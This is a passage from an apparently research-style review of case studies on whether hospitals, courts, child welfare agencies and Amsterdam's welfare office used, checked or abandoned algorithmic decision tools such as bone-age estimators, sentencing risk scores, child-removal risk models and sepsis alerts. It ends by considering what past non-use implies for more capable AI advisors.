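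In the children's department, radiologists estimated bone age, a measure of skeletal maturity that helps doctors decide whether to prescribe growth hormone. They compared an x-ray of the child's hand with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age. They had welcomed the bone-age tool because they thought computers would be good at this kind of matching. But it gave ages such as 11 years and 8 months, which were more precise than anything in the textbook, and the radiologists rarely changed their minds because of it. One radiologist put a boy's bone age between 8 and 9, while the tool's estimate was close to 10. The radiologist studied the same x-ray and textbook again, found nothing new and kept the first estimate.

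Lebovitz and colleagues write that the breast and bone-age groups either ignored the tools' outputs or accepted them without much reflection. But every unexamined output they describe in detail is one a radiologist ignored, so their study is weak evidence of blind acceptance. The Patriot crews are a better example, because they followed classifications they had no time to check. The radiologists had already reached an opinion, which probably made them more likely to ignore the tool. Blind acceptance would still have been easy in the bone-age department, where the software automatically entered its estimate in the draft report.

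### Why only the chest radiologists checked

The departments differed in what a second look could reveal.

| | Lung nodules | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main images | Many thin CT slices with adjustable contrast | Four flat and four three-dimensional mammogram images | One x-ray of the hand |
| Tool's output | Circles around suspected nodules | Shapes over areas classified as malignant | An age in years and months, and whether it is normal |
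| Hardest part of the task | Finding every nodule | Judging whether an abnormality is malignant | Little difficulty until the tool disagreed |
| Usual response to disagreement | Examine the area, then accept or reject the mark | Glance at the area and dismiss the mark | Look at the same images again and keep the first estimate |

A radiologist can often tell by looking whether a circled spot on a CT scan is a nodule or a vessel. The chest radiologists also had fairly explicit rules for judging how dangerous a nodule was, such as whether it measured more than five millimeters or had grown since an earlier scan. It is harder to tell whether tissue marked on a mammogram is malignant, because malignant and healthy breast tissue can look almost the same. Colleagues often disagreed even after a full analysis. In the decision model's terms, a second look was much more likely to settle the matter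 in the chest department than in breast imaging.

Time pressure could also explain the difference between the chest and breast departments. If checking the marks added one minute per patient, a breast radiologist with 100 patients would need another hour and 40 minutes a day. Lebovitz and colleagues don't report how long the chest radiologists, who were also busy, spent on each case. The bone-age group is more informative because its radiologists had only seven or eight bone-age evaluations a day, among 40 to 50 other diagnoses, and considered them simple. At least one of them tried to find out why the tool disagreed but failed because there was nothing further to examine, so a lack of evidence seems a better explanation than a lack of time.

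The groups also valued their tools differently. Chest radiologists believed theirs caught nodules they would have missed, while breast radiologists thought theirs mostly made extra work. This difference could be a cause or a result of checking the tools' marks. A radiologist who checks the marks learns how often they are correct, but one who cannot check them sees only repeated disagreements. The chest tool may also have been right more often when it disagreed with the radiologists, but nobody measured this. General enthusiasm for AI does not explain the pattern, because it was similar in all three departments.

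The radiologists gave several reasons for neglecting the breast and bone-age tools. They said they could not tell how the tools produced their outputs, but they also complained about irrelevant marks, wasted time and estimates that looked wrong. These were remarks by individual doctors, not an official explanation from the hospital.

A leader of AI research at Urbanside told the researchers that explanations were unnecessary as long as users could see that a tool performed well. This position is close to the Validation View. It does not describe what the breast and bone-age radiologists did, though it may be right about what doctors ought to accept.

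### Pennsylvania's sentencing tool

Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which courts began using in July 2020, is strong evidence that being unable to check a tool is not the main reason judges don't use it. The instrument is simple and outsiders have tested it, but judges have not been more willing to use it. It estimates whether a defendant will be convicted again within three years of release by adding up points for age, gender, earlier convictions, juvenile record and type of offense. A defendant under 21 gets five points for age, for example, and one over 49 gets none. The total ranges from 0 to 18.

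Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University audited the tool in 2019. They recommended dropping the high-risk category because it was inaccurate, or at least raising its cutoff. They also advised against using gender, and against a separate scale for violent crime because that scale produced too many false positives. The state's sentencing commission raised the cutoff and left out the violence scale, but kept gender and the high-risk category.

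*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) reports interviews with 15 criminal court judges from five counties, along with probation officers and current and former commission staff. Pruss had approached 86 judges, a response rate of 17%. Only two of the 15 said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember a case where it changed what they did. Several called it useless or worthless.

Fifteen volunteers cannot represent a whole state, and Pruss discloses having taken part in activism against such technology. But the commission's own figures support the central finding that the tool had no effect on the decision it was supposed to influence. Pruss also argues that judges who agreed to an interview probably knew more about risk assessment than most, so the sample may understate how widely judges ignored the tool.

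County practice was one of three organizational causes that Pruss identifies. If a defendant was at low or high risk, the tool recommended that the judge get more information, usually a presentence report on the defendant's background. It did not recommend a sentence. Judges already had habits about ordering these reports, and nearly half of those interviewed did not find the reports helpful. In the two most populous counties, the reports contained facts that a judge could learn by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more, and one judge refused to keep someone in jail for another eight weeks because of a computer program.

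Another cause was how the commission had changed the tool under public pressure. An early version showed judges a defendant's risk score and how it compared with other people's. After critics objected that the tool would reinforce racial bias, the commission reduced the display to "Additional Information" for low- and high-risk defendants and "NA" for everyone else.

The last cause was poor communication. The pandemic disrupted the commission's training campaign, and several judges asked Pruss where on the sentencing form the recommendation appeared. One didn't believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview.

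Pennsylvania is a less clear counterexample than its published points suggest, because judges saw a shortened display. A judge who saw "Additional Information" could not tell whether the defendant was at low or high risk, and one judge told Pruss that they would have liked to see "the math". Difficulty in checking may have contributed to the neglect, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause. Judges who didn't know the tool existed could not have rejected it for being opaque, and a better explanation of the score would not have made the report useful to judges who didn't want it. Of four judges who strongly supported risk assessment in general, only one regularly consulted this tool.

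About half the judges worried that the tool ignored a defendant's humanity, and others mentioned racial bias or preferred their own judgment. According to Pruss, these doubts were usually secondary and came up later in the interview, when judges were asked about other concerns. The closest grade is "contradicted", because the commission had published the scoring rules and had the tool audited. But nobody had shown that the tool would improve sentences, so the judges may not have given up anything useful.

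### Virginia's judges and pretrial officers

Virginia has used a short scoring sheet statewide since 2002 to identify drug and property offenders who could safely receive an alternative to prison. It relies on facts such as age, gender and earlier convictions. Unlike Pennsylvania's tool, it makes a recommendation about the sentence itself, and judges changed their sentencing in response, according to Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). A 2019 version of the paper reported longer sentences for defendants with higher scores and shorter ones for those with lower scores, though judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

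The change did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. Judges systematically departed from the recommendations, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that the judges had goals besides preventing crime. In simulations, following the recommendations strictly would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people. Young offenders are more likely to reoffend, so a risk tool gives them more points, but a judge who accepts that prediction may still override the score because he or she regards youth as a reason for mercy.

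Practical limits also affected how judges used the tool. In fiscal year 2016, only 42% of the low-scoring offenders received an alternative sentence, and individual judges' rates ranged from 7% to 85%. In a mail survey about the tool answered by 85 of the state's 161 circuit judges, most said they usually or always considered the score, but about seven in ten rated the local alternatives to prison, such as drug treatment, as less than adequate. A judge with no treatment program nearby may be unable to act on the score, even if it is easy to check.

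Simple scores can also be harder to verify than they look. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions, 48 of them in Virginia. Officers there use a different points-based tool to recommend whether a defendant should stay in jail before trial. They can override its recommendation by giving the court a written reason, but they can also influence the score less visibly through how they record the facts. For example, one item asks whether the defendant works at least 20 hours a week, and an officer told Riley that any steady work should count, whether or not the person paid tax on it.

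A judge who added up the points would find no mistake, because the officer's judgment comes before the addition. The same problem affects the Public Safety Assessment. Its published weights let lawyers recalculate a score by hand, but not check the facts that go into it. Riley found that localities in one state interpreted the same risk factors differently, so the same record could produce different scores.

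### Call screeners in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced its child welfare tool in August 2016. When someone reported possible abuse or neglect, the tool gave the call screener a score from 1 to 20 without explaining it. If the tool predicted an especially high risk that a child would be removed from home, the screener could decline to send an investigator only with a supervisor's approval.

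A software fault then caused the system to wrongly enter zeros for facts in some families' records, so screeners saw scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions on 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 in which the screeners had been free to choose.

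The screeners took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. Among reports that met the threshold for a supervisor's approval, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They also used their own judgment. Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest.

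The screeners seem to have chosen well. After investigating reports in this range, the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, but to only 15% of the others. Across all investigated reports, the share that led to services for a new case rose from 18% to 21% after the agency adopted the tool.

De-Arteaga and colleagues judge the screeners partly by the tool's corrected score, which could also be wrong about a child. Their other measure, the offer of services, reflects a decision by the same agency. The screeners also may not have noticed any errors. A family whose score was too low had a more worrying record than the score suggested, so a screener who read the record and listened to the call would have been more likely to investigate anyway. The results do show that other evidence still influenced screeners' decisions when the score was wrong.

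The screeners were less consistent in resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of reports when the system displayed a high-risk flag, which they needed a supervisor's approval to override. They still investigated 57% of the reports where the flag appeared only because the score was wrong. What the callers said may have justified some of those investigations, but the need for approval probably discouraged some overrides.

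Screeners could check a score because they still had the caller's account and the county's original records, and because they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that an explanation of the score might have exposed the false zeros or persuaded screeners that they didn't need to open the original records. New staff who have only worked with the score might be worse at checking it.

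*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarizes another study of the county, in which screeners received very little information about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable because it behaved unexpectedly. They made a group game of figuring it out, in effect attempting the audit that their employer had not shared with them.

Overrides also affected racial disparities. Pruss cites a 2022 study by Cheng and colleagues, who found that screeners' decisions produced a smaller gap between Black and white children than the algorithm alone would have. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not significantly change existing disparities. The two findings are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared the screeners with the algorithm, while De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool.

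### A randomized trial in Colorado

A trial in a large Colorado county provides better evidence on whether an unexplained score can improve decisions. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 children whose families were reported between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. They could see scores for the children in about half of the households, chosen at random, but not for those in the rest. Each score ranged from 1 to 20 and reflected the child's risk of removal from home within two years.

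The workers knew what kinds of data the tool used but were not told why a particular score was high or low. Managers encouraged them to look at the score but did not require it. The teams wrote the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available, so the lack of explanation did not stop them from consulting it.

Access to the score appears to have protected children. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. A broader index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment also fell, with slightly stronger statistical evidence. Using hospital records avoids judging the agency by its own decisions.

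The workers achieved this while investigating about the same share of reports at every score, with or without the tool. The children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm when the team had seen the scores, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognizing which children were safe.

Their notes may help explain this result. Teams with access to the scores wrote more about who lived in the household, who had custody, and what was new compared with the family's history. The score summarized past records but did not reflect the current allegation. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together the history and let them concentrate on what had changed. They cannot rule out that seeing any number would have had a similar effect.

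These workers therefore used the score as a prompt for their own inquiry. Like the Allegheny screeners and the chest radiologists, they could compare it with other evidence, since they could look up nearly all the information behind it. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the tool did better than an agency would have done by following the scores alone. The researchers had to calculate that comparison because the law did not allow the county to leave the decisions to an algorithm.

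The trial covered one mostly white county, and its results for Black children are based on small numbers. The tool's developer also helped lead the research program that included the trial. Even so, the trial is the strongest evidence in this group of studies that staff can use an opaque tool well.

### Separating checking from other causes

Agreement with a tool is a poor measure of its influence unless there is a comparison group without it. In Colorado, an auditor who compared scores with decisions would have found almost no relationship and might have wrongly concluded that workers ignored the tool. In Pennsylvania, the same auditor would have counted a judge as complying if the judge ordered a report when the tool recommended one, even if the judge had never heard of the tool.

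Direct observation avoids some of these mistakes, but it rarely isolates a cause. The radiology departments, for example, differed in their images, workload and perhaps the quality of their tools. In interviews, people may give whichever reason the question brings to mind. Some Pennsylvania judges were embarrassed to admit that they didn't know about the tool, and others declined to take part for that reason.

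The Colorado trial allowed a fair comparison of workers with and without access to a score, but it did not vary how easily workers could check one. To measure the effect of checking, a hospital or agency would have to give all its staff the same tool and randomly choose who also gets help checking its output. Urbanside could have tried this, because its bone-age algorithm could produce a heat map of the areas that influenced its estimate, but the hospital had not installed that feature. A set of reference x-rays at intervals of a few months would have been a better aid to test, because radiologists could have compared them with an estimate of 11 years and 8 months.

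## Which aids to checking brought tools back into use

A study can show that a verification aid brought a tool back into use only if it establishes that staff rarely used the tool or had stopped using it, that use rose after the aid was added, and that nothing else explains the rise. None of the best-documented cases from hospitals and public agencies meets this standard. Some institutions replaced a distrusted tool with a different one and changed staffing and training at the same time. In others, staff used the tool from the start, so there was no lost use to restore, though these cases can still show which aids staff managed without.

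Dietvorst and colleagues came closer to an answer with forecasting experiments that changed one thing at a time, but they gave people control over the forecasts rather than a way to check them.

### Evidence that the tool works

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had already tried automated alerts for patients whose condition was getting worse, including those with sepsis. Staff tired of the alarms, and patients did no better. The hospital's next system, Sepsis Watch, used a neural network to estimate each emergency patient's risk of developing sepsis every hour. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) describe its introduction in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. Clinical leaders cared most about precision and accepted a model that was harder to interpret to get it, partly because doctors treat sepsis in largely the same way whatever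 its cause.

For three months before the launch in November 2018, the system ran silently on live patient data. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases, each after a 72-hour delay, to see whether they had set the alert threshold sensibly.

The silent run alone did not persuade everyone. Sendak and colleagues found that hospital leaders and managers wanted statistics, while frontline clinicians cared more about individual patients' cases. Doctors and nurses who had helped design the system promoted it to their colleagues as home-grown, and the team avoided the term "artificial intelligence".

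Nurses used Sepsis Watch continuously during its six-month pilot, and in June 2019 Duke extended it to two community hospitals. But Sendak and colleagues, who built the system, give no response rate for the old alerts and no patient outcomes for the new ones. Duke had also changed the model, the screen and the people who received the alerts, so the silent run was one of several possible reasons for the better reception.

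Los Angeles County made a bigger change. After Project AURA, which used a closed model, the county's child welfare department worked with university researchers on a model that the county would own. Three of the department's offices began using it in August 2021. Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues describe the model in *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*.

The model uses 292 features of a report and the family's history to predict whether a child will enter foster care within two years. It marks the highest-scoring 10% of open investigations for "enhanced support", which mainly means closer attention from a supervisor. The researchers tested it on 69,403 records held out of the training data. Of the children it would have flagged, 56.9% entered foster care, compared with 13.8% of all the children investigated. It would have flagged 40.8% of the children who entered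 care.

Foster care placements partly reflect the agency's own decisions, so the researchers also looked at deaths. They identified 19 homicide victims whose earlier investigations had involved a child aged 10 or younger. The model would have flagged 10 of the 19 (53%) before they died, compared with about 10% of the children who did not die. The difference is large, though 19 deaths are too few for a precise estimate.

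Outsiders could check far more of this model than of AURA. The county published the features and the error rates. A team at Carnegie Mellon University wrote its own code and confirmed the results for each racial and ethnic group, two professors reviewed the ethics, and the research firm Mathematica monitored the pilot. The county also lost little accuracy by choosing a form of regression. The model's AUC was 0.83, compared with 0.84 for an earlier statewide model made of many decision trees.

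An open model can still be hard to interpret. Suppose families with many earlier reports nearly always have many earlier investigations too. The fitting method may put all the weight on the reports, and a reader could wrongly conclude that investigations don't matter. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues warn that the weights of individual features can mislead for this reason.

In September 2024 the department adopted the tool permanently and announced that three more offices would receive it. Los Angeles County DCFS's *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety* (2024) claims "significant improvements in child safety" in the pilot offices and no increase in racial disparities, but gives no figures. The department analyzed the results with the Children's Data Network, the research group that had led the model's development, so the evaluation was not independent.

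Los Angeles County returned to predictive scoring after giving up a closed tool, but nearly seven years separated the two pilots, and the county had changed the tool's purpose. AURA listed children who might be in grave danger, while the new model flags open investigations that may need more of a supervisor's time. California's social services department had advised against attaching a predictive model to any specific decision, and the county followed that advice. A wrong flag now takes up some of a supervisor's attention. This largely addresses Nash's first objection to AURA, the burden of responding to thousands of wrong flags, and would do so even if the model were secret.

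Allegheny County also had its tool reviewed several times. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes a competitive procurement in 2014 and an ethical analysis by two academics, who approved the tool largely because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. A consulting firm's study of how the county had introduced the tool followed in January 2018. In April 2019 the county published an evaluation of the tool's effects by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford University, and a detailed account of the methods came out a month later.

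De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners were already taking the scores into account in 2016 and 2017, so those last three documents cannot explain why screeners used the tool. There was also no earlier use to restore, because Allegheny County DHS's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* reports that the county had no structured risk assessment before the tool. Publishing the methods may not have helped screeners much, since another study found that they knew little about the tool. The reviews may have been more useful for defending the tool against outside critics.

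According to the county's summary of later research, screeners investigated fewer low-risk reports and more high-risk ones after the tool arrived, and the racial gap in investigation rates for the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6% to 1.8%. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found no significant change in disparities, and the county acknowledges that the estimates vary in size and precision.

A randomized trial provides stronger evidence than an audit because it measures what people achieve with the tool. In the Colorado trial, teams regularly consulted an unexplained score even though they faced no professional penalty for ignoring it. Grimon and Mills report that the teams had trained beforehand on examples in which the score should not determine the decision. For instance, state law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has a low score because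 of having no history with the agency. When the trial ended, the county made scores available for all newly reported children, years before the researchers published their results.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a similar trial covering 4,752 referrals of children in Northampton County. Supervisors received a risk score along with the usual case records. Access to the score led to more foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, though part of that reduction may have occurred because children in foster care no longer lived in the homes that had prompted the reports.

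*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women in the much larger Swedish mammography trial. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists working without it detected 73.8%. The AI group had no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, although that difference was not statistically significant. In interim results, AI had reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

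The trial counted the cancers that radiologists found and missed with and without AI, so people can accept its results without knowing why the software marked a particular spot. This is the kind of evidence required under the Validation View. A trial of their own software could have given the breast radiologists at Urbanside reason to take its marks more seriously, but they still would not have known which marks to believe. The Swedish figures also don't show whether good trial results make reluctant radiologists use a tool more.

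### An audit that ended a tool

Better evidence can also give an institution a reason to stop using a tool. Source-code inspection in New York exposed a flaw that the DNA laboratory had not disclosed. In Amsterdam, the city did the checking itself.

Amsterdam's caseworkers screen every application for welfare benefits and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) explains that the model used 15 facts about each applicant and was of a type designed to be understandable, like the readable pneumonia model. The city gave journalists several versions of the model.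 The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project, but a council representing welfare recipients opposed it.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that, in tests, the original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones. Among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33.3% of the non-Dutch applicants and 39.6% of the Dutch ones. The first comparison suggests a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the second suggests a bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then reweighted the training data by nationality, and most of the gap disappeared in tests.

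During a live pilot in the summer of 2023, the gap returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. The model sent more people to investigators than before and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city had set the cutoff too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cutoff would have produced fewer flags, but it is harder to explain why the bias changed direction.

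The city had promised in the Dutch Algorithm Register to decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, would have liked about 12 more months to improve the model. The grade is "contradicted" because the city could inspect the model, measured its errors and acted on them. The tool was also not useful, at least in the form tested. The city found the problem only when it ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, even though it could read the model beforehand.

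According to the Pulitzer Center, Amsterdam then returned to having caseworkers do the screening, although its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city had stopped using the model because it showed the same bias in the pilot. Amsterdam has repeatedly postponed a promised report on the caseworkers' bias.

### Making single outputs easier to check

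Clinicians at a 285-bed community hospital in the northeastern United States disliked a sepsis alert that was easy to understand. It appeared whenever a patient met at least two standard criteria for inflammation and one for organ dysfunction, so a doctor could check the rule against the patient's chart. But the alert kept reappearing after doctors had ruled out sepsis, and in studies of similar alerts at other hospitals, fewer than 20% of flagged patients had sepsis. Starting in late 2017, the hospital replaced the alert with TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), a machine-learning system developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University.

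For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used TREWS. All of them preferred it to the old alert, though most could not say how it differed, and some wrongly believed it also checked fixed thresholds. They did not think understanding the system's logic in an individual case would change their decisions.

TREWS explained its predictions by listing the patient's measurements on screen and putting a star beside the most important ones. It chose these by replacing each value with the population average and calculating how much the predicted risk changed. Clinicians had little time to explore this feature, so it is probably not why they accepted the system.

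The clinicians cared more about being able to check the patient. At their request, the developers held back each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. A doctor who received an alert could then go to the bedside and look for symptoms, much as the lung radiologists could examine a circled spot. In the decision model, this raises *d*, the probability that a check settles the matter. But waiting for a sign gives up some of the early warning that makes a prediction valuable. Before symptoms appeared, clinicians could not check the individual case. When interviewers asked what would persuade them to act at that stage, the clinicians suggested evidence about the tool: trial results, or the experience of dismissing an alert and later learning that the patient had sepsis.

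Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS produced 31,591 alerts, and clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, usually within three hours. About 38% of the evaluated alerts were confirmed as sepsis. Henry and colleagues note that users of most other systems respond to 6% to 45% of alerts, unless the hospital employs dedicated staff. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

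These response rates are not fully comparable, because TREWS asked clinicians to confirm, dismiss or pause each alert, and a quick dismissal counted as a response. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes much of the difference to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design TREWS, but acknowledges that the systems also differed in data, prediction target and institutional support. Precision probably mattered too, since investigating alerts is more worthwhile when more of them are correct. At 38% precision, a doctor who investigates will find sepsis about three times as often as at the first Epic model's 12%.

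The TREWS hospital comes closer than Duke to showing that staff can accept alerts after rejecting them. But it had no records of the old alerts, so Henry and colleagues could not compare the two systems directly. The hospital had also replaced the entire tool. The change is evidence against opacity being the main obstacle, because clinicians preferred a model they did not understand to a rule they could have looked up.

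Evidence on whether TREWS saved lives comes from a study by Adams and colleagues of 6,877 patients with sepsis. According to the summary in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. Clinicians did not respond at random, so the patients whose alerts they confirmed quickly may have differed in other ways. The study also compared fast and slow responses to the system, not hospitals with and without it. Several of the researchers disclosed financial ties to Bayesian Health, which markets the technology (Medical Xpress, 2022).

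Randomized evidence on sepsis alerts is scarce. Only three of the 11 studies in the review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* measured what happened when hospitals used the alerts. One of the three was a randomized trial in Thailand. In that trial, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when doctors had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under usual care.

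Child welfare workers were more interested in explanations than the sepsis clinicians were. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 screeners in a Colorado county that was introducing a score from 1 to 20, of the type Grimon and Mills later tested. In practice sessions on past reports, the teams tended to disregard scores they disagreed with. One team told the researchers, "Wish we knew how we got to the score."

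The researchers designed several displays to go with the score. The most popular one listed the facts that had raised or lowered the score, such as a child's age or the number of earlier reports. Thirteen screeners analyzed up to seven sample cases each and rated this list helpful in 91.8% of their 73 analyses. They rated a display of past cases with the same score helpful in 20.5%, and one that let them change a fact and see the new score helpful in 16.4%.

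The displays increased some screeners' trust in the score, because the factors made sense to them, and reduced others' trust, because the model left out something important or the list was confusing. Some of the confusion was avoidable, because the model recorded a child's age both as a number and as a set of age groups, so the list could show age as very important in one entry and nearly irrelevant in another.

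A good aid should reduce trust when the score is wrong, but the study could not test whether this one did. Zytek and colleagues combined real descriptions of allegations with artificial data about the families, so no true outcomes existed. They also did not measure whether the explanations led screeners to use the score more in their daily work. Workers in the Colorado trial managed without such a list, perhaps because they could look up nearly all the information behind a score.

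The evidence from child welfare is less varied than the number of places suggests, because the same researcher, Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology, helped develop the models in Colorado, Los Angeles and Allegheny County and also worked on *Sibyl*.

In Los Angeles, the designers gave supervisors easier access to the family's history instead of an explanation of the model. The "enhanced support" label comes without a score or reasons, but supervisors can open a short overview of the family's past contact with the department, with up to 16 warning signs that staff in the pilot offices identified as important. Finding this information in the state's old case management system takes a long time. The designers rejected requests to include dozens more items because they wanted the overview to prompt a closer reading of the file, not replace it.

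The overview reduces *c*, the effort a check takes, even though it does not show why the model flagged the family. It is available for every open investigation, so it would be useful even without the model. The department did not report in its 2024 announcement how often supervisors opened the overview.

### Changing who does the checking

At Duke, earlier alerts had gone to frontline staff who were tired of alarms. Sepsis Watch sent its alerts to a rapid-response nurse, who carried a tablet and also looked after patients elsewhere in the hospital. The clinical team set the threshold so that this nurse would receive no more than about four high-risk alerts an hour. On an average day, about 14 emergency patients met the criteria for sepsis and about seven more were at high risk. The nurse phoned an emergency physician about each of these patients, and no patient went on the treatment list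 until the physician had reviewed the case and agreed.

This arrangement moved much of the work of checking from the physician to the nurse. It also made a warning harder to ignore, because the physician had to answer a colleague instead of closing a message on a screen. But since reviewing the alerts was part of the nurse's job, the continuous use of Sepsis Watch shows that the hospital staffed the system properly and doesn't show whether physicians trusted it. Building and introducing the system also took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting the work of students and trainees.

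Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and the physician Eric Topol propose a clearer division of labor in radiology. They argue that radiologists currently don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) outlines three arrangements that they want hospitals to test:

- AI prepares the background from the patient's records, and then the radiologist interprets the images.
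- The radiologist interprets the images first, and then AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

The first two arrangements would avoid some of the direct disagreements that frustrated the radiologists at Urbanside, but somebody would still have to verify the AI's summary or draft. In the third, nobody would check the cases that AI handled alone, so a hospital would need very good evidence about the tool as a whole. The Air Force's collision-avoidance system depended on advance testing for the same reason. Rajpurkar and Topol also call for a way to certify clinical AI systems. They present no evidence that their proposed separation of roles has increased the use of any tool.

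Responsibility can also take the form of a right to appeal. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI decisions. Staff who use a tool might respond differently, because the recipients were judging decisions that would affect them.

The table sets out the main cases, with the change in use and the change in the quality of decisions listed separately.

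| Aid | Case | Design | Change in use | Change in decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run and a nurse who reviews alerts | Sepsis Watch, Duke | Pilot at one hospital | Continuous use in the pilot, then two more hospitals; no figure for the old alerts | Not reported |
| Alerts held back until symptoms appear | TREWS | Interviews at one hospital and observational data from five | Clinicians evaluated 89% of alerts; no figure for the old alert | Lower mortality when clinicians confirmed alerts quickly, but not randomized |
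| Published features and error rates, outside reviews, and a family history overview | Los Angeles risk model | Pilot in three offices | Permanent adoption and three more offices, years after a different tool ended | Department reports better child safety, without figures |
| Published methods, ethics review and evaluations | Allegheny County | Before-and-after studies | Screeners used the score before most of the documents appeared | More investigations of high-risk reports and fewer of low-risk ones |
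| Randomized trial | Colorado county | Scores available for about half of households | Consulted in at least 73% of decisions; no earlier use to compare | Injury admissions 21% lower |
| Randomized trial | Northampton County | Supervisors received scores for some referrals | Decisions changed for children at highest predicted risk | Fewer later reports of maltreatment |
| Randomized trial | Swedish breast screening | AI-supported reading compared with two radiologists | Not a measure of voluntary use | 80.5% of cancers detected, compared with 73.8% |
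| List of facts behind each score | *Sibyl* | 13 screeners and sample cases | Not measured | Not measured |
| Bias tests and a live pilot | Smart Check, Amsterdam | Nearly 1,600 real applications | City ended the project | No better than caseworkers |
| Separate roles for AI and radiologists | Rajpurkar and Topol | Proposal | No data | No data |

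## What past non-use implies for more capable AI advisors

Most of the tools in the case records gave a score, a flag or a mark on an image. An AI advisor can write several pages about a whole decision, such as whether to remove a child from home. A pessimistic argument predicts that institutions will waste much of this ability:

1. Institutions leave unused what they cannot check.
2. More capable advisors give advice that is harder to check.
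3. Therefore, the most valuable advice will go unused where the stakes are highest.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion about high stakes also depends on how the extra blame for wrongly following the tool grows with the loss from a wrong decision. In the decision model's worked example, the official had to be more than 75% sure that an unchecked tool was right before following it. If the loss and the extra blame are both ten times larger, the threshold is still 75%. If only the loss is ten times larger, the threshold falls to about 55%, because the extra blame is small compared with the loss. A larger loss also justifies putting more resources into checking the tool.

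High stakes therefore lead to neglect only if blame grows faster than the loss, or if serious decisions are also harder to check. Either may be true in some institutions, but the Patriot crews had seconds to make life-and-death decisions and followed the software.

### Adoption ahead of audits

The case records already cast doubt on the claim that institutions don't use tools they cannot check. Hundreds of hospitals ran Epic's first sepsis model before outsiders had published a large test of it. The US government's lists of its own AI systems add to the doubt. According to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the think tank Brookings, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and about five times as many as in 2023.

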